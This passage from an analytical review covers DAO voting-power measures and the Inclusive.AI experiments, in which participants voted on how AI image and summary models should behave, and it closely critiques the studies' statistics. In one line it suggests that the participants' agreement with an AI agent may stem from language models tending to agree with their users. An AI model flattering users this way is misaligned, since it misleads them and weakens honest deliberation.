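| DAO | Gini | Nakamoto | Bloc min-entropy | Largest bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.997 | 20 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Nouns | 0.779 | 35 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Uniswap | 0.999 | 28 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Aave | 0.995 | 9 | 0.54 | 69% |

Optimism, Uniswap and Aave have almost identical Gini coefficients but differ quite a bit in how their voters align. Fábrega and colleagues warn that their measure of alignment doesn't directly support comparisons between DAOs, and recommend it mainly for following one DAO over time.

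The measure's main weakness is that it can't distinguish people who obey a leader from people who simply agree. To validate it, the team compared Uniswap's early polls with its final votes, where earlier discussion should have produced more consensus. Min-entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66, as they expected. They count this as centralization, though members who had discussed a proposal and settled their differences might consider it a success. An owner with several addresses could also avoid detection by using some of them to vote differently.

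Spreading power more evenly brings a risk of large-scale vote buying, because a briber then has to reach many small holders instead of a few whales. Austgen and colleagues built a prototype "Dark DAO" that could buy votes on a large scale while hiding who had sold them. They consider it a realistic future threat but not a present one, because today's DAOs are so centralized.

### Who decides the votes

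A study of Decentraland, a virtual world that its users govern through a DAO, provides an independent check on the hundred-DAO figures. In *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (2025), Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed analysed 2,547 proposals and 166,970 votes by 8,272 addresses between May 2021 and June 2024. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.982, and 15 voters held more than half of the voting power. Sharma and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.979 and a Nakamoto coefficient (the number of voters who could together take control) of 15, although they count the voters needed for a quorum rather than a majority. Fábrega and colleagues, using data on only 285 proposals and 1,244 voters, put the Nakamoto coefficient at 6. The Nakamoto coefficient therefore varies much more with the choice of data than the Gini coefficient, which barely changes.

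Peña-Calvin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.044 between power and participation, close to the 0.033 in the hundred-DAO table. They conclude that power and participation are unrelated in practice. That interpretation is better than treating every statistically significant positive correlation as a sign of poor decentralization, because with thousands of voters even a trivial correlation is significant.

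Powerful voters in Decentraland rarely seem to impose their will. On average, the winning option received 87% of the voting power and 76% of the individual votes, so most voters usually got what they wanted. Peña-Calvin and colleagues suggest that large holders may agree with the others or not care, because most proposals concern everyday matters such as adding locations to a list or approving virtual clothing. Snapshot also shows the tally during the vote, so a large holder can wait and step in only if they dislike where the result is heading.

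Landslide votes are common across DAOs, and proposal authors may contribute a lot to them. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, examined 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. They estimated how an option's share of the voting power varies with each of three features, holding the others constant. An option that the proposal's author voted for had a share 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option without the author's vote. The advantage was 27.1 points for an option that approves the proposal and 7.7 points for the option listed first.

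Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. Among proposals where both the author and others voted, removing the author's tokens cut the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so about two thirds of it came from other people. Authors don't appear to be joining a winning side late, since they voted first in 54% of proposals with at least ten voters.

This fits an interviewee's account, in the ten-DAO study, of holders copying influential voters without reading the proposal. But Balietti and colleagues call it only an association. Proposal authors may have learned in forum discussions which option others prefer, and weak proposals often never reach a vote. In the largest financial DAOs, where voters have more reason to inform themselves, the advantage was only 27 to 33 points. The paper's suggestions include hiding the tally until voting closes and showing how much of the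 result comes from the proposal author's own tokens. Neither would change a DAO's Gini coefficient, which doesn't measure this kind of influence.

Unequal power also doesn't show whether a DAO makes good decisions. *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a 2026 review of DAO designs and their economic effects, concludes that governance by code seems to work best where decisions recur and feedback is quick, so participants can learn from the results. Lending services that regularly adjust interest rates fit this description well, even though financial DAOs are among the more unequal in the hundred-DAO study.

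## Inclusive.AI: DAO voting applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues ended the ten-DAO paper with advice for DAO designers. They wanted voting power to be separate from money, with non-tradable votes allocated by reputation, by contributions or equally to each person. DAOs that already had tradable tokens could adopt quadratic voting instead. The team also recommended moving the whole process on-chain, building tools that track each proposal after the vote, and developing an AI aid that checks facts and nudges voters to read proposals instead of copying influential members.

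The team then built Inclusive.AI, a website where people discuss how an AI model should behave and vote on changes to it. OpenAI paid for it through its Democratic Inputs to AI grants. In their report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues give the example of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Many blind users protested when its AI service stopped describing people in pictures, a change made without consulting them. The researchers wanted to give those users a way to influence such decisions.

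| Advice for DAOs | Inclusive.AI |
|---|---|
| Votes that money can't buy | Followed: researchers gave out the tokens |
| Votes based on reputation or contributions | Not used |
| One person, one vote | Not tested, though half of the groups had equal tokens |
| Quadratic voting | Used in half of the groups |
| On-chain execution | Left out: votes ran on Snapshot |
| Tracking after the vote | Left out |
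| AI aid that checks facts | An AI chat about values, with no fact-checking described |

Most of these matches are inferences. On the University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the team writes that they are building on insights from their DAO analysis. In the later papers, they also cite the ten-DAO study when they explain their choice of voting methods and warn about whales, but they don't go through the earlier recommendations one by one.

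The hundred-DAO paper came out too late to be the published basis for the first experiment. The project page described that experiment when even the ten-DAO paper was still under review. But the page also mentions earlier work on "100+" DAOs, so the team may have had some of the data by then.

Since nobody could buy tokens on Inclusive.AI, the researchers' reason for using quadratic voting also changed. They now wanted it mainly because it lets a minority put more weight on an issue it cares about.

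### A session on the platform

Participants sign up by email, and a service called Web3Auth creates a blockchain wallet for each of them in the background. In the first experiment, participants then saw a picture that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". It showed a female nurse and a male CEO. An AI agent asked participants whether the picture should look different, then asked about their reasons.

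The next step was a live group chat, with suggested topics for people who didn't know how to begin. Participants disagreed more with one another than with the AI agent. The researchers suspect this is partly because language models tend to agree with their users.

For the vote, a smart contract credited voting tokens to each participant's wallet. Participants divided their tokens among four options on Snapshot, signed the vote through Web3Auth, and then took a survey. The session lasted about an hour, and each participant received $40.

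In their 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues write that Inclusive.AI records votes and proposals on-chain. But the platform uses Snapshot, whose off-chain voting they had criticized in their paper on ten DAOs. A smart contract could not have carried out the voters' decisions anyway, because OpenAI controls DALL-E.

Participants also couldn't make proposals. The researchers wrote the four options, drawing on the discussions:

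1. Use the current model as it is.
2. Use additional information about the user.
3. Track and apply the user's preferences.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

Many participants wanted several different images to choose from, an option missing from this list. They didn't object to stereotypes outright, and some pointed out that most nurses are women. Others worried that personalization would invade their privacy or narrow what they see, yet two of the three options for change involved personalization. DAO members' choices are similarly limited when only a few addresses can submit proposals.

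### The vote on images

The experiment had two rounds, the first with 102 people from countries in the Global South such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second with 75 blind people in the United States. The platform randomly assigned each person to quadratic or "ranked" voting, and to an equal distribution of tokens or a 20/80 distribution, in which 20% of participants received 80% of the tokens. In ranked voting, people split their tokens among the options instead of ranking them, and each token counted as one vote.

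The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that people gave to each option.

| Group | Current model | User information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, quadratic, equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Round 1, quadratic, 20/80 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Round 1, ranked, equal | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| Round 1, ranked, 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Round 2, quadratic, equal | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
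| Round 2, quadratic, 20/80 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Round 2, ranked, equal | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Round 2, ranked, 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

Tracking preferences had the highest average in every group in round 1. In round 2, flags or tags came first in three of the four groups. Keeping the current model came last or nearly last everywhere.

The researchers used a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on several outcomes at once. Voting method was associated with how people divided their tokens in round 1 (p = 0.023) but not in round 2 (p = 0.38). The main difference in round 1 was that quadratic voters gave 11 percentage points less to the option of using more user information. Only about half of those tokens went to other options, and the rest seem to have gone unused, since the round 1 averages add up to less than 100%, especially under quadratic voting.

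This doesn't show that quadratic voting changed what people wanted, because the same preferences can produce different token shares under the two methods. Someone who wants to give one option twice as many votes as another must divide their tokens 2 to 1 under ranked voting but 4 to 1 under quadratic voting.

In the group chats, participants talked only with others in their own experimental group, so one persuasive person could have swayed several votes. Because the analysis treats every participant as independent, such a shift would look like an effect of the voting rule.

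Token distribution had no significant effect at the usual 5% level in either round, but Sharma and colleagues call a round 2 result with p = 0.08 significant. It comes from an analysis that lets the effect of token distribution depend on the voting method. Because they coded both factors as 0 or 1, this test compares equal and unequal tokens only among the 36 people who used ranked voting. Among them, the average share for flags or tags fell from 41% to 22%. With so few people and several tests, this result justifies another experiment at best.

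In the same version of the analysis, the effect of voting method in round 1 is no longer significant (p = 0.107). That test covers only the 49 people with unequal tokens, so the smaller sample may explain the change.

None of these tests can show whether unequal power changes the winner. Suppose 5 of 25 voters have 16 tokens each and the other 20 have one each, which is a 20/80 distribution. The five put everything on option A and the twenty put everything on option B:

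- The average token share is 20% for A and 80% for B.
- Under ranked voting, A wins by 80 votes to 20.
- Under quadratic voting, each of the five has 4 votes, so the result is a tie at 20 votes each.

The researchers averaged the share of tokens each person gave to each option, so a person with 16 tokens counted no more than a person with one. They tested whether people divide their tokens differently when tokens are distributed unequally. To find out who gains from the inequality, they would need to add up the votes under each rule. In their report to OpenAI, they state that different configurations produced different winners. That may be true of the vote totals, but their statistical tests didn't compare those totals.

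### How participants rated the process

Participants seemed to like the platform. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.23 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for whether they would trust the process to reflect public consensus. The researchers claim an advantage over centralized decisions, but they didn't test for one. Every group used the platform, so the scores don't show that people prefer it to a survey or to a decision by the company.

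They also asked participants to rate the process on scales adapted from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures democracy in countries. Quadratic voting had mixed results here:

| Rating | Difference under quadratic voting | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the method | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
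| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |

In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues emphasize fairness and equality and don't explain the lower ratings. They also write that people found quadratic voting better at maintaining order, but the printed coefficient is −0.33, which would normally mean people found it worse.

Their main text mentions no correction for multiple tests. According to the report to OpenAI, the survey produced 23 ratings (13 questions about the process and ten democracy scales). If voting method had no effect, about one of the 23 would still have a p-value below 0.05, on average. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the results in the table is close to that.

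The survey finding that most deserves confidence is that people prefer an equal distribution of tokens, whichever voting method they use. People with equal tokens were much less worried that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes (a difference of 0.97 on a five-point scale, with a p-value reported as 0.000). They also gave higher ratings for electoral democracy (p = 0.001).

The reported number of participants varies. The report to OpenAI gives 183, with 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The 2026 article gives 177, with only 75 in the second round, and its main text doesn't explain the difference of six. The project page gives 235. Adding the 56 people in a pilot study to the other totals gives 239 or 233, so the pilot may explain most of the gap but not all of it.

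The researchers also reused the demographic percentages from the report to OpenAI unchanged. These percentages fit a group of 184 people, and the satisfaction figures fit only 138 answers. The article gives the share of participants from the Global South as 50%, although 102 of 177 is 58%. These discrepancies are too small to overturn the main results, but they make it unclear which participants each figure describes.

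### The vote on political videos

The team's second experiment dealt with politics instead of images. They first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists about a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate and ChatGPT's summary of it. The interviewees found the summary factually accurate but thought it missed the tone, the personal attacks and the background viewers would need.

The researchers then recruited 114 members of the US public, who discussed the same summary with an AI agent and in groups before voting. The study again tested each of two voting methods with each of two token distributions. This time the team used a pilot study to help shape the ballot, replacing technical options such as "context-aware adaptation" with ones that participants could more easily understand.

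*Aligning AI with Public Values* reports these average token shares, in percent:

| Group | Current model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Ranked, equal | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 |

More specific facts had the highest average in all four groups, and analysis of the speakers' emotions came second. *Aligning AI with Public Values* states in its abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but reports no test of this on the votes. The results suggest that the preference for facts was fairly stable.

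They also conclude that powerful voters influenced the result, because the gap between the feedback loop and emotion analysis was smaller when tokens were split 20/80. Average shares can't show this, for the same reason as in the image experiment. The gap also shrank by only 2 points under quadratic voting and 5 points under ranked voting, which could easily be chance in groups of about 30 people.

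The contrast between experts and the public is also less clear than in the abstract, where the researchers write that journalists emphasized emotion and narrative while the public wanted facts and emotional neutrality. Emotion analysis was the public's second choice, and many participants complained that the summary left out the hostility of the debate, though others liked being able to get past the arguing. Participants also disagreed about fact-checking, which some considered essential and others thought could itself be biased. The journalists did not vote, so the two groups can't be compared directly.

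The survey results partly contradict those of the image experiment. *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), the first preprint of the video study, reports that quadratic voting raised ratings of liberal democracy by 0.25 (p = 0.036). In the image experiment it lowered them by 0.21. The rating for political equality rose in both studies.

The wording of the questions may be part of the problem. One question on liberal democracy in the video survey was whether AI models would operate without interference from their developers. A question on political equality was whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens. Someone could answer either question without thinking about the voting method.

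### Whether a vote binds a developer

The papers and university pages report no case in which OpenAI or another developer changed a model because of these votes, though OpenAI may have used the results internally. Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* describes people from OpenAI as collaborators on the project but doesn't mention any decision that the company adopted. In the 2026 article, the researchers treat real-world deployment as a future step.

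Some participants doubted that their votes would matter. One blind participant expected developers to prioritize commercial needs or decide that serving disabled people was too much work. In the video study, some Republican and independent participants wanted more transparency about what developers would do after the vote. These were minority views. In the image experiment, about 81% of those who answered agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately, though participants had no way to check whether this happened.

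Sharma supports the platform because, she argues, surveys collect opinions without letting people discuss them or reach a shared decision. She says a system like this could reflect majority opinion and still protect minorities on sensitive subjects. She and her colleagues suggest adding a "Challenge this Response" button to tools such as ChatGPT. The button would open a discussion with other users, followed by a vote on how to improve the model.

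The experiments offer some support for the first part of this case. People with no special training discussed a difficult question and used an unfamiliar voting method, and most enjoyed it. But every group had access to the discussions, so the experiments can't show whether talking improved the decisions. In exit interviews, many participants said that they had learned from others but still voted according to their own preferences.

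The evidence that quadratic voting protects minorities is weaker. In both papers the researchers write that it gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but neither experiment included a one-person-one-vote group. In each round of the image experiment, all participants came from the same underserved population, so there was no majority for quadratic voting to protect them from. The researchers also suggest giving extra votes to the people a decision affects most, such as blind users of an accessibility tool, but they didn't test this. In the 20/80 groups, they gave the extra tokens to supposed "early adopters".

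In response to the doubts about developers, the team points to government guidelines and future audits. They also argue that a permanent record of each vote would let outsiders inspect how people agreed on a model update, and that a company could use it as evidence of "community consent" in a legal dispute. Such a record could show that a vote took place and which option won, but not that the company followed the result. An option like "track and apply user preferences" is so broad that a company could claim almost any kind of personalization follows it.

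Even DAOs that control their own money sometimes fail to carry out what members have approved. Voters on Inclusive.AI have less power to get their decisions carried out, because they control neither the model nor the money behind it. The tracking tools that Sharma and colleagues recommended in 2023 would help only if the developer agreed to publish what it changed and why. Anyone can read a DAO's smart contracts on the blockchain, but outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trains DALL-E.
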